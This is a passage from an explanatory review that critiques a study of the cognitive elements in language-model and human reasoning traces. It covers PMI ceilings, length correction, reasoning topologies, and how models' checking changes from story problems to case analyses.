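A corrected score can therefore be higher than 2, the top of the original scale. In a 50-word transcript, a 2 becomes about 3.0.

The researchers use the logarithm of trace length because the total score rises more slowly as traces get longer. In human traces, each doubling of length adds roughly the same amount to the total score. In model traces, the logarithm of length explains 58% of the variation in the total score, while length itself explains 6%.

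That supports using a logarithm, but not necessarily dividing by it. If the total score follows $a + b\log w$, then dividing by $\log w$ leaves $b + a/\log w$, which still depends on length unless $a$ is zero. The correction also treats every element alike. Logical coherence scores 2 in almost every model trace, long or short, so the correction lowers its score as traces get longer, even though the text is just as coherent. A regression that estimated the effect of length separately for each element would avoid this. Allocation needs no correction, since the factor is the same for every element in a trace and cancels when the score is divided by the total.

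### Association with success and its ceiling

To find out which elements go with correct answers, Kargupta and colleagues use pointwise mutual information, or PMI. If $P(e)$ is the share of traces that contain an element, $P(S)$ the share with a correct answer, and $P(e,S)$ the share with both, then

$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(e,S)}{P(e)\,P(S)}$$

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 traces are correct, 300 contain backward chaining, and 240 are correct and contain it. If correctness and backward chaining were unrelated, about 180 traces would have both. The observed count is 1.33 times that, and the natural logarithm of this ratio gives a PMI of 0.29. A PMI of zero would mean no association, and a negative one would mean that backward chaining was more common among wrong traces than among correct ones.

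The study uses two variants of PMI. Positive PMI replaces negative values with zero, so an element associated with failure gets the same score as one with no association. Normalised PMI divides PMI by $-\log P(e,S)$, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the example, normalised PMI is 0.29/1.43, or about 0.20.

An element that appears in nearly every trace cannot have a high PMI. The share of traces with both the element and a correct answer can't be larger than the share with either one, so $P(e,S)$ is at most the smaller of $P(e)$ and $P(S)$. Putting that into the formula gives

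$$\text{PMI} \le \log\frac{\min(P(e),P(S))}{P(e)\,P(S)} = \log\frac{1}{\max(P(e),P(S))}$$

In the 2025 version, Kargupta and colleagues described logical coherence as common but only weakly associated with success. It appeared in 91% of traces and had a PMI of 0.091. With natural logarithms, the highest possible PMI for an element that common is $\log(1/0.91)$, or about 0.094. The table compares logical coherence with two other elements from the same version, using an assumed 61.3% rate of correct answers, which is the average for the text models in the 2026 version.

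| Element | Share of traces | Reported association | Highest possible | Reported as % of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 91% | 0.091 | 0.094 | 96% |
| Spatial organization | 9.8% | 0.252 | 0.489 | 51% |
| Evaluation | 53.5% | 0.031 | 0.489 | 6% |

Spatial organization has the strongest reported association with correctness, but logical coherence has the strongest relative to the maximum possible for each behaviour. If the 0.091 for logical coherence comes from a single pool of traces, about 67% of the traces with logical coherence were correct and only about 2% of those without it, so incoherence would be an excellent predictor of failure. The low association for evaluation is harder to explain by a low maximum, because it could have been much higher.

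Before anyone relies on this, the study's code needs checking for the base of the logarithm and for whether the 0.091 is an average over problem types. With base 2, the ceiling is 0.136 and the success rates become about 65% with logical coherence and 21% without it, which is still a large difference. Averaging over problem types can only raise the ceiling, and it does so more when the types differ more. For example, if an element appears in 99% of traces on one type and 83% on another, its average share is 91%, but the average of the two ceilings is 0.098. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging would also raise the reported association.

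Normalising does not solve the problem. The highest possible normalised PMI is

$$\frac{\log(1/\max(P(e),P(S)))}{\log(1/\min(P(e),P(S)))}$$

In the 2026 version, on one type of shared problem, logical coherence appears in 99% of model traces, with a normalised PMI of 0.04, and in 54% of human traces, with a normalised PMI of 0.48. If 80% of the models' answers were correct, their highest possible value would be about 0.045, so the gap does not show that coherence matters much more for people. Comparing success rates with and without coherence would be easier to interpret, although the models' rate without it would rest on very few traces.

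An association also depends on how answers are graded. For the shared problems, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a reference answer five times, and the answer counts as correct if most of the votes rate it at least as good as the reference. Because GPT-4.1 also scores the elements, any bias it has toward a certain style could raise both the presence scores and the share of correct answers, creating a false association.

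### Building a reasoning topology

PMI treats a trace as an unordered collection of elements. To study order, Kargupta and colleagues build reasoning topologies from the spans, using only elements with a score of 2. They sort the spans by starting position and compare them in pairs. A PARALLEL edge means two spans cover almost the same text. In the 2025 version, the distance between their starts plus the distance between their ends had to be under 20 characters. A CONTAINS edge means one span largely covers another, with an overlap of more than 80%. A NEXT edge means one span follows another, and each element keeps only its first NEXT edge.

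These rules, as printed in the 2025 version, do not always match their names. For example, a span from character 0 to 100 contains a span from 40 to 60, but the printed condition for CONTAINS requires the first span to end no later than the second. The pair is classed as NEXT instead, because the second span is only 20% as long as the first. If the code follows the printed rules, the topologies show some nested spans as a sequence.

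The researchers then combine the graphs of many traces into two topologies for each type of problem. The typical topology starts with the element that most often comes first, then repeatedly follows the most common edge to an unused element until it has seven elements. They build the successful topology the same way, but use the starting element and edges with the highest normalised PMI with success, and stop early if no remaining edge has a positive value.

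Each choice depends only on the current element, so the whole path may not appear in any trace. If 60 of 100 traces go from selective attention to decomposition and 55 go from decomposition to verification, as few as 15 might do both. Since each element appears only once, a topology also cannot show a model checking, backtracking and checking again, which reasoning models often do. A NEXT edge shows only that one element came after another, such as verification after forward chaining, while a verify arrow in ReasoningFlow identifies the statement that the model set out to check.

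### Which traces researchers can study

Of the 10,597 text problems in the central study, about 57% are algorithmic, meaning that a fixed procedure leads to the answer, and another 27% ask the model to recall facts. Case analysis, design and dilemmas together make up about 5%. An average over all traces therefore mainly describes how models calculate and recall facts. The main source of text problems had no dilemmas, so the researchers turned 290 disputed claims about biomedicine and geopolitics into questions.

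At least eight of the sixteen text models learned from traces that R1 generated, so the sixteen are not fully independent. These eight are the six that DeepSeek distilled from R1, plus s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B. Models from different companies may also produce similar reasoning traces. Lee and colleagues compared how often each combination of node and arrow types occurs, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The difference was 0.083 between two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models from the same two families.

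The image traces come from Zebra-CoT, a training dataset. Its makers took some traces from online sources and wrote templates for others, then had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the templates to make them more varied and coherent. High coherence scores for these traces may therefore reflect the editing rather than how any model reasons.

Kargupta and colleagues explained in the 2025 version that they left out commercial models such as Gemini because these show users only a summary of their reasoning. A summary could reduce three failed attempts and a dozen checks to "after trying several approaches", and a coder would then be measuring the summary's style. Researchers can still study traces from some large American companies' models. Lee and colleagues analysed those of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B, and Zoumpoulidi and colleagues those of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The choice of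 model clearly made a difference in the second study, where remembering accounted for 28.4% of the steps in Phi-4-reasoning's maths traces, compared with 9% to 13.5% for the six DeepSeek and Qwen models.

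## Comparing targets with traces, element by element

In the 2025 version of their study, Kargupta and colleagues described three kinds of mismatch between model traces and what papers target. In the 2026 version, they dropped these categories and described a partial match.

### The mismatches in the 2025 version

Kargupta and colleagues gave compositionality (targeted by 38% of papers), context alignment (47%) and knowledge alignment (56%) as examples of elements that were common targets but appeared inconsistently in traces. They did not include context awareness, although it was the most common target, at 70%.

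Other elements appeared in traces even though few papers targeted them. The only example the researchers gave was "profundity", which 16% of papers targeted and which they described as consistently present in model outputs. None of the 28 elements has that name, so they probably meant productivity, which the same version describes as frequent in image and audio traces. This is uncertain because they took profundity as a sign of meta-cognitive patterns that nobody had designed, whereas productivity is a reasoning invariant. Evaluation would have been a clearer example, since the 2025 version reported it in 8% of papers and 53.5% of traces.

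The researchers also listed elements that papers neglected and traces rarely showed: self-awareness (16%), temporal organization (22%), ordinal organization (27%) and spatial organization (10%). The papers and traces agree here, but both fall short of what the researchers think good reasoning needs. The researchers consider these elements essential for non-linear thinking, mental simulation and monitoring one's own thought.

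Several of these examples fit poorly with the 2026 scores for the 30 problems that both people and models solved. Compositionality averages 1.69 out of 2 in model traces, tied for third among the 28 elements. Temporal organization (0.98), ordinal organization (0.88) and self-awareness (0.80) all score higher than verification (0.67), and productivity is only eighteenth, at 0.75. Of the four supposedly scarce elements, only spatial organization is still scarce, at 0.03. The 2025 claims were about the main collection, which has a very different mix of problems, so the new scores don't directly refute them, but they show that an element can change category when the problems change.

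The 2026 version says only that research trends are "partially reflected" in traces. Its main example is verification, which developers optimise heavily. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models verify often on problems with clear solutions and less on those without. They also note that few papers target goal management or self-awareness, and that people and models differ in both on ill-structured problems. They give no overall measure of how closely targets and traces match.

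### Twelve elements side by side

The text of the 2026 version gives the share of papers that target each of twelve elements. The table lists these shares beside the models' and people's average presence scores, corrected for length, on the 30 shared problems. The last column, which is not from the study, is the models' score divided by the people's.

| Element | Share of papers | Score in model traces | Score in human traces | Models ÷ people |
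|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context awareness | 58% | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Verification | 54% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.63 |
| Decomposition and integration | 52% | 1.52 | 0.86 | 1.77 |
| Conceptual processing | 49% | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Knowledge alignment | 48% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| Sequential organization | 46% | 1.82 | 1.09 | 1.67 |
| Goal management | 24% | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.53 |
| Temporal organization | 22% | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.24 |
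| Self-awareness | 13% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Causal organization | 12% | 0.96 | 0.79 | 1.22 |
| Spatial organization | 10% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Backward chaining | 9% | 0.46 | 0.35 | 1.31 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If $d$ is the difference between an element's rank among papers and its rank among model traces, then for $n$ elements

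$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 206}{12 \times 143} \approx 0.28$$

Context awareness ranks first among papers and tenth among traces, which contributes 81 of the 206 in the sum of squared rank differences. Removing it raises the correlation to 0.47, while removing spatial organization, which is near the bottom of both lists, lowers it to 0.07. Because the correlation depends so much on single elements, it can only illustrate the comparison. Even if the twelve elements were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.74.

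The researchers chose these elements to show which ones papers target most and which they target rarely, so the elements are not a random sample and the middle of the list is missing. The model scores come from only 450 traces, one from each of fifteen models on each problem. The two scales also measure different things, and they still do after ranking removes the units.

The human scores are a useful check because research on language models presumably didn't shape how the participants think. Across the twelve elements, the order in model traces has a rank correlation of 0.80 with the order in human traces, compared with only 0.28 with the order in the papers. Much of the order in model traces therefore probably comes from the problems and the scoring method, which people and models share here.

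Dividing the models' scores by the people's removes some of that shared influence, and the resulting ratios seem to match research targets better. Five of the six most targeted elements score at least 1.6 times as high in model traces as in human ones. The exception is context awareness, which people display more than models do. None of the six less targeted elements scores more than 1.53 times as high in model traces as in human ones.

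This is the best evidence in the table for a partial match, but the pattern could have other explanations. Models solved far more of the problems than people did, and correct traces contain more of most elements. Among correct traces alone, the ratio for sequential organization falls to 1.26, below the 1.30 for goal management. People also leave out familiar steps when they think aloud, which could raise the ratios for decomposition and sequential organization. Papers and training may also emphasise the same elements because both concentrate on problems with checkable answers.

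### Why the largest gaps arise

Context awareness may mean different things in papers and in traces. A paper on retrieving documents for a "context-aware" system, for example, could succeed completely without making a model more likely to mention its own circumstances. Kargupta and colleagues do not sort the 58% of papers by what they mean by context, but someone could test this explanation by doing so for a sample.

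The problems also give a model few circumstances to respond to. In the 2025 version, one example of context awareness comes from a person designing a healthcare reform, who finds a Columbia University web page and says it seems a reliable source. A model that works only from the wording of a problem has no such page to judge. Models show more context awareness when a problem involves several people with competing interests. They score 0.79 higher on case analysis, which includes business cases and policy questions, than on story problems, which are calculations embedded in a short narrative. The 0.51 in the table is an average over ten case analysis problems, ten story problems and ten diagnosis problems.

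However, the problems cannot explain the whole gap, because people faced the same ones. Context awareness ranks thirteenth of the 28 elements in human traces and twenty-fifth in model traces. People score only slightly higher on it than models (0.62 against 0.51), but models score higher on almost every other element. People and models therefore probably do differ in context awareness, though by much less than one would expect given that 58% of papers target it and it is "among the rarest" elements in traces.

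The mix of problems matters even more for verification. Models' verification scores are 0.76 lower on case analysis than on story problems, so a set with more calculations would move verification up the list. The presence score also doesn't count how many times a model checks its work, so training that makes a model check more often might hardly change the score. The average could then understate the effect of research on verification.

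Sequential organization has the opposite gap and ranks higher among traces than among papers. A paper counts only if its design deliberately takes the order of steps into account, whereas almost any worked solution has steps in some order. The 2025 version suggested that models favour sequential organization because they are trained to predict one token after another. That may contribute, but sequential organization is also the third most prominent element in human traces, and people who explain a solution aloud also have to put their steps in order.

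Causal organization scores 0.96 although only 12% of papers target it. A third of the problems require a diagnosis, which is hard to give without linking symptoms to causes. Spatial organization is near zero for people as well as models, which suggests that the problems rarely required it. It is frequent in the image traces of the main collection. Its low rank on both lists is therefore weak evidence that it is scarce because researchers neglect it, though the rank correlation would fall close to zero without it.

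### Gaps in a field and gaps in a paper

All of these gaps are measured across the field, so they don't show whether any single paper achieved its aim. Testing that requires the paper's own model, ideally with traces on the same problems from before and after training. Even if each of the roughly 144 papers on backward chaining had successfully trained a small model to work backwards, the 0.46 in the table would be the same, because the surveyed papers generally did not build the fifteen models that produced the traces.

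Timing weakens the connection further. The text models came out in 2025, and the researchers had collected the papers by November of that year. A paper that appeared after a model's release could not have influenced that model. Papers that only test an ability also could not have changed any model directly.

Researchers may also target an ability because models lack it. The most targeted elements could then be among the rarest in traces even if the research works, because its effects would appear only in later models. A comparison at one point in time cannot distinguish this from research that has no effect. A more informative study would code the papers and technical reports that describe how each of the fifteen models was made, then compare each model's traces with its makers' aims.

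The behaviours a paper targets can differ from those its model displays in its traces. Verification, the second most common target in the pool of papers, appeared in R1-Zero's traces even though DeepSeek did not target it in training.

### Where untargeted reflection comes from

DeepSeek attributed R1-Zero's reflection to reinforcement learning. Essential AI's paper *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested whether the ability is already present before reinforcement learning, during pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The company used 40 checkpoints, or saved versions, from the pre-training of the open OLMo-2 models, which have 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters.

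In one set of tests, the company gave each checkpoint a problem and a chain of thought that contained a planted error, such as an arithmetic slip, and ended in a wrong answer. It then added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. In another set, the checkpoint had produced the faulty reasoning itself. One 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, trained on only about 5% of its eventual 4 trillion tokens, continued with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

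*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tested 40 checkpoints on six datasets, for 240 combinations. The checkpoints overcame at least one planted error in 231 of these combinations and at least one of their own errors in 154. This criterion is easy to meet, because a single success is enough and some datasets have thousands of questions. The paper also counts every correct answer after a faulty chain as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error, so a model that ignored the chain and solved the problem afresh would count.

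The trend over training is stronger evidence. Accuracy after planted errors rose with the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the datasets. Explicit reflection, in which the text acknowledges a mistake, also became more common, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 for planted errors and between 0.49 and 0.88 for the models' own. Correcting their own errors was harder, and the models learned to do it less readily than to acknowledge them, with a correlation for accuracy as low as 0.09 on one dataset.

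Essential AI also examined what the word "Wait," contributes, using school maths problems. It compared three conditions: no added word, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". If $e$ is the share of attempts in which "Wait," leads to explicit reflection, accuracy approximately follows

$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e \times \text{acc}_{\text{told}} + (1-e) \times \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{told}}$ is the accuracy of a model that has been told about the mistake, and $\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy without any added word, among answers that don't mention an error. With invented values of 60% and 20%, and a model that reflects explicitly in 40% of attempts, accuracy would be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. As pre-training continues, $e$ rises, so the same word becomes more useful.

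These results fit the idea that pre-training gives a model the ability to follow "wait" with a correction, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write "wait" on its own. That would explain how R1-Zero came to reflect without being rewarded for reflecting. If attempts that include a correction reach the right answer more often, rewarding right answers also reinforces correction. But Essential AI did not test DeepSeek's base model and left open how these early signs of reflection develop during later training.

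*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looked at traces as a kind of conversation. It compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model built on the same base, on 8,262 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each trace posed and answered its own questions, shifted perspective, set perspectives against each other or reconciled them. After controlling for the problem and the length of the trace, R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to pose and answer questions, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views.

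This comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek also trained R1 on examples of the thinking it wanted. Kim and colleagues therefore trained small base models, including a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, with rewards only for accuracy and format. One task was the Countdown game, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. The models began to question themselves and shift perspective more often, although neither behaviour was directly rewarded. This is better evidence that rewarding accuracy can increase an untargeted behaviour. It does not show that reinforcement learning created the behaviour, since Essential AI found that Qwen2.5 models could also recover from planted errors, and that larger ones did so more often.

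Conversational habits may also make other elements more frequent. Kim and colleagues found a direction in the activations of a small model distilled from R1 that was associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they amplified it, the model verified, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards more often. A reward that favours one conversational habit could therefore increase several of the 28 elements that no one had targeted.

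At least seven of the fifteen models the table draws on may have copied their reflection from R1's traces. Kargupta and colleagues propose coding traces from checkpoints at successive stages of training, which could show whether each element first appears in pre-training, distillation or reinforcement learning.

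## How displayed reasoning changes with the type of problem

The scores compared so far are averages over calculations, diagnoses and policy questions, and for some elements the average doesn't describe any of the three well. Models often check their work when the answer is a number but much less often when it is a recommendation, while people's checking changes far less. Kargupta and colleagues found this by sorting problems using education researcher David Jonassen's 2000 scheme.

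### Jonassen's types of problem

Jonassen described problem solving as turning an initial state into a desired one. Ten of his eleven problem types lie on a scale from well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a known method that leads to a predictable answer, to ill-structured ones, which have an unclear goal and several defensible answers. The invented examples below share a setting so that only the problem type changes.

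| Type | Place on the scale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Story problem | Well-structured | A clinic's three nurses each give 14 vaccinations an hour. How long do they need for 630? |
| Diagnosis-solution | Intermediate | Since the clinic moved its bookings online, older patients have missed twice as many appointments. Work out why and propose a remedy. |
| Case analysis | Ill-structured | The clinic is losing money. Should it stop opening in the evenings, given what patients, staff and the local hospital want? |
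| Dilemma | Ill-structured | The clinic has one dose of a scarce drug and two patients who need it. Who should get it? |

The well-structured group also includes algorithmic problems, such as converting a temperature, and rule-using problems, such as adapting a recipe, where any method that follows the rules will do. Decision-making and troubleshooting are intermediate. Design and strategic performance, such as flying an aircraft, are ill-structured, although the collection has no strategic-performance problems. The scale does not include logic puzzles or two categories the researchers added, factual recall and creative tasks.

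Some problem types differ only slightly. Troubleshooting ends when the solver finds the fault, while a diagnosis-solution problem also requires a remedy. Choosing a college counts as decision-making rather than a dilemma because at least one option should be acceptable, whereas no answer to a dilemma satisfies everyone affected. In the 2026 version, OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems in the main collection. It labeled only 539 of the 10,597 text problems as ill-structured: 149 case analyses, 153 design problems and 237 dilemmas. Most or all of the dilemmas are the converted claims about biomedicine and geopolitics, so the results may not apply to more personal dilemmas.

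A problem's structure is different from its difficulty. An olympiad geometry problem is well-structured but very hard. Almost anyone can offer a passable opinion on what hours a clinic should keep, even though that question is ill-structured.

### Thirty problems for people and models

The 30 shared problems are split equally among story problems, diagnosis-solution problems and case analyses, with two levels of difficulty in each type. None requires specialist knowledge. The set includes no dilemmas or design problems, so the human results for ill-structured problems apply only to case analysis.

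The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to think aloud. Each person solved between 1 and 13 randomly assigned problems, with an average of 5.7. After removing 19 transcripts that were nearly empty or not in English, the researchers had 1,346 transcripts from 236 people, with a median of 45 per problem. Of these people, 215 solved problems of all three types, so differences between the types are unlikely to reflect differences between the people who solved them. The researchers compared these transcripts with 450 model traces.

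One diagnosis problem, which addresses the reader as "you", describes a friend who takes a day or two to answer messages but is attentive in person and active on social media. One participant answered as the person concerned and explained that slow replies hurt because timely texting mattered to them. Olmo-3-7B, an open model, wrote about "the situation the user described". Both diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles. The participant's answer displayed context awareness and self-awareness, the two elements on which people clearly score higher than models overall. Part of that difference may therefore come from whether the respondent answers as the person in the situation. A problem about somebody else's friend would test this.

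### How the human comparison changed

The 2025 version's comparison of people and models produced different results. The 18 participants solved problems from the main collection and could search the web. In a set of 30 hand-coded traces, abstraction was clearly present in 54% of human traces and 36% of model traces, and self-awareness was clearly present in 49% of human traces and 19% of model traces. Kargupta and colleagues concluded that people show more abstraction and conceptual processing, while models default to "surface-level enumeration".

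One of their examples was a classic puzzle in which the solver must explain why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A participant noticed that the missing corners always have the same colour, which leaves unequal numbers of black and white squares, while every domino covers one of each. The participant used 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632, listing the squares along a diagonal one by one and repeatedly returning to whether the corners had the same colour.

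In the 2026 version, the difference in abstraction is reversed, with an average score of 0.79 in model traces and 0.49 in human ones. Models score higher on 25 of the 28 elements, including conceptual processing. People still score slightly higher on self-awareness.

Almost everything about the comparison changed between the versions, so it is hard to say what reversed the result. Abstraction reveals the trick in the chessboard puzzle, but a policy question usually has no such trick. People coded the 2025 traces, while GPT-4.1 coded the new ones. The 2025 percentages counted only traces in which an element was clearly present, whereas the new averages include partial presence. The larger sample makes the 2026 result better evidence about these 30 problems, but neither version shows that people or models reason more abstractly in general. The researchers themselves described the 2025 human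 traces as qualitative reference points.

Other studies use think-aloud data more narrowly. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) analysed nearly 5,000 transcripts of people playing the Game of 24, an arithmetic game. Language models converted each transcript into a graph of the player's search, and they agreed with human coders almost as closely as human coders agreed with each other. A similar check on the 28 elements would help show whether the change of coder mattered.

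*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had a model continue a learner's spoken reasoning by one step, then compared the result with what the learner said next. Its title describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". This fits the logical coherence scores on the 30 shared problems (1.90 for models and 1.32 for people), although imitating a student is a different task from solving a problem.

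### From story problems to case analysis

To measure how reasoning changes with problem type, Kargupta and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each element. For story problems and case analyses, it amounts to

$$s' = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 T + \beta_3 GT + u + v + \varepsilon$$

Here $s'$ is the length-corrected presence score, $G$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person, and $T$ is 1 for a case analysis and 0 for a story problem. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for problems and reasoners that tend to have high or low scores, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. From story problems to case analyses, the score changes by $\beta_2$ in people and by $\beta_2 + \beta_3$ in models. For verification, $\beta_2$ is −0.16 and $\beta_3$ is −0.60, so the score falls by 0.16 in people and 0.76 in models.

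The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 17 of the 28 elements. The table gives the changes for some of the elements.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Decomposition and integration | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Selective attention | +0.05 | −0.20 |
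| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Context awareness | +0.66 | +0.79 |
| Strategy selection | +0.52 | +0.67 |
| Productivity | +0.63 | +0.84 |
| Sequential organization | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| Forward chaining | −0.72 | −0.64 |

People verify less than models, so their scores have less room to fall. Their average verification score over all 30 problems is 0.41, which makes a fall of 0.76 practically impossible. A rough calculation, which is not in the study, allows for this by assuming that scores on diagnosis problems lie between those on the other two types. Verification then falls by about a third in people and by 65% to 82% in models, while evaluation falls by about 12% in people and by 51% to 61% in models. Both falls are still larger in models, though for verification the difference is less extreme than the raw figures suggest. A low starting point cannot explain the difference in goal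 management, because people's scores rise.

The researchers also report that people use 41% fewer elements on case analyses and models use 26% fewer, counting only elements that are clearly present (a score of 2). But the average scores, summed over all 28 elements, rise by about 4.6 points in people and 3.2 in models. For example, if a trace's scores on three elements change from 2, 0 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1, the total rises from 2 to 3 while the number of clearly present elements falls from one to zero. Reasoning about case analyses seems to include more elements but develop fewer of them fully.

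### Checking and checkable answers

Kargupta and colleagues think people monitor their reasoning more closely when they are uncertain, whereas models do so when an answer can be checked. People without a fixed procedure have more reason to track their goals and what they don't know. A model that learned to check its work through training with verifiable rewards may stop checking when there is nothing to recompute.

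This explanation fits verification, evaluation and goal management, but not context awareness and strategy selection, which are also meta-cognitive controls and increase more in models than in people. It therefore works better as a claim about monitoring than about all of what the researchers call "meta-reasoning".

Story problems and case analyses also differ in ways other than whether the answer can be checked. Case analyses involve several people with competing interests and require an argument instead of a number. Checks may also be easier to recognise in a calculation. If a model repeats 14 × 3 in its trace, a coder will readily mark it as verification. If the trace contains "but would the night staff accept that?", the coder might mark context awareness instead, even though the question tests a conclusion. This difference in coding would affect human transcripts too, but less so if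 people rarely repeat their calculations aloud.

Studies of other subjects partly support the researchers' explanation. *From Thinking to Output* (2025) compared several reasoning models and found that their reflection was generally deepest in coding and maths, where answers are easiest to check. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on fact-seeking questions. The model's traces relied on synthesis, summary, explanation and comparison, whereas an existing dataset of mostly maths and coding traces showed self-verification, calculation and backtracking. The subject matter and the training both differed, though, so either could explain the difference.

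Reasoning models often check their work extensively even on easy problems. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that reflective steps often made up a third or more of a maths trace, and that their share was highest on MATH500, whose problems are easier than those from the AIME competition. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that models used 5 to 20 times more computation than necessary on simple tasks, mainly through excessive verification and exploration, with no gain in accuracy. Both results suggest that checking is partly a habit rather than a response to uncertainty. However, a lower share of reflective steps on hard problems may not mean less reflection, because those problems also need more steps of other kinds.

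Traces seem to get longer as problems get harder. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for everyday reasoning problems that people got wrong more often. This held after controlling for problem category, prompt type and another model's outputs.

Harder problems can also change the kind of thinking in a trace. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that applying a procedure accounted for about 47% of steps in the middle of traces on school maths problems, and about 40% when the same kind of problem had larger numbers. On the competition problems in MATH500, the share of applying steps fell faster, and analysing stayed at 18% to 20% of steps for longer. Evaluating became more common towards the end of traces on every task, including the tasks of judging whether an argument was valid and choosing the right order of adjectives. On those two tasks, it was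 also common in the middle, where the model was evaluating the argument or word order in the question rather than monitoring its own work, although both activities have the same label. All of these tasks have definite answers, so the results don't show what happens on open problems.

Harder problems can make models more or less certain, depending on the task. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' certainty from the probabilities they assigned to their own sentences. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became less certain as the Countdown number game got harder, but more certain as the number of speakers grew in puzzles about who is lying. The paper suggests that certainty rose in these puzzles because the models were repeating the speakers' statements, which are easy to predict.

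It would take an experiment to find out whether training on checkable answers causes the drop in monitoring. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) has a useful design for one. It trained models by reinforcement learning on the same maths problems in multiple-choice and free-form formats, and also compared maths with general knowledge while keeping the format constant. Format influenced the models' strategies more than subject did, which is another reason for caution about comparing a story problem with a case analysis.

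A similar experiment could train two copies of one base model on the same mixture of problems. A program would score one copy's answers, and a judge that also considers the quality of the argument would score the other's. If verifiable rewards cause the pattern, the first copy should lose more of its monitoring on case analyses than the second. A simpler test would use one model and change the question. For the clinic, one version could ask whether to stop opening in the evenings, and another how much money that would save. If the model checks much more in the second version, checkability affects how much it checks, but the test would not show that the model learned this from its rewards.

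### Do the elements matter more on open problems?

Kargupta and colleagues also argue that elements predict success better on less structured problems. They suggest that solving a problem with a known procedure is mostly a matter of carrying it out accurately, while success on an open problem depends much more on choosing the right elements. They measure how well elements predict success with positive pointwise mutual information, averaged over the elements. The accuracies below are averages over problem types and the sixteen text models.

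| Group | Text problems | Accuracy | Association with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-structured | 6,856 | 62% | 0.091 |
| Intermediate | 288 | 52% | 0.298 |
| Ill-structured | 539 | 58% | 0.217 |

The association is 2.4 times as strong on ill-structured problems as on well-structured ones, but it is strongest on intermediate ones. It rises as accuracy falls. The measure could produce some of this pattern, because its maximum is higher when correct answers are rarer. For an element that is less common than correct answers, the maximum is about 0.47 on well-structured problems, 0.66 on intermediate ones and 0.55 on ill-structured ones, using natural logarithms. These maxima differ much less than the reported associations, so accuracy alone explains only a small part of the gap. Very common elements have even lower maxima, and more elements are clearly present on well-structured problems,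 which could explain some of the rest.

Differences between models may matter more. Accuracy ranges from 30.5% for the weakest model to 81.3% for DeepSeek-R1 on algorithmic problems, and from 4.8% to 86.9% on diagnosis-solution problems. If the researchers pooled traces from all models to calculate the association, as their results by problem type suggest, any element that stronger models happen to display more often will appear to predict success.

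Suppose that a strong model displays an element in 80% of its traces and a weak model in 20%, and that the element makes no difference to either model's success. If the models answer 70% and 50% of the problems correctly, the association in their combined traces is

$$\log\frac{(0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5)/2}{0.5 \times 0.6} = \log\frac{0.33}{0.30} \approx 0.10$$

If they answer 90% and 10% correctly, the association rises to $\log(0.37/0.25)$, or about 0.39, even though the element is equally useless in both cases. These figures are invented, but they show that a wider spread of ability could produce differences as large as the reported ones. Calculating the association separately for each model would remove this effect.

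Chance can also raise the average, because setting negative values to zero stops random errors in the two directions from cancelling out. This matters most in small samples, and the intermediate group has both the fewest problems and the highest association.

Success also means something different on open problems. For a story problem, the judge compares an answer with the known solution. For a problem without a verifiable answer, the reference is a response from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the 2025 version. Under this scoring, Qwen3-32B succeeds on 94.5% of dilemmas and 78.2% of algorithmic problems. This difference hardly shows that the model is better at resolving moral and political conflicts than at following a procedure. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that cover many considerations, traces with more elements may also tend to produce higher-scoring answers.

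*MoReBench* (2025) scores reasoning about moral situations against lists of specific criteria. Most models' traces met between 72% and 85.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but the average for clear reasoning was only 48%. *MoReBench* also found that recent gains in maths and code had not fully carried over to moral reasoning. Separate scores would make it easier to see which part of a good answer an element of a trace is associated with.

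### Which elements come first

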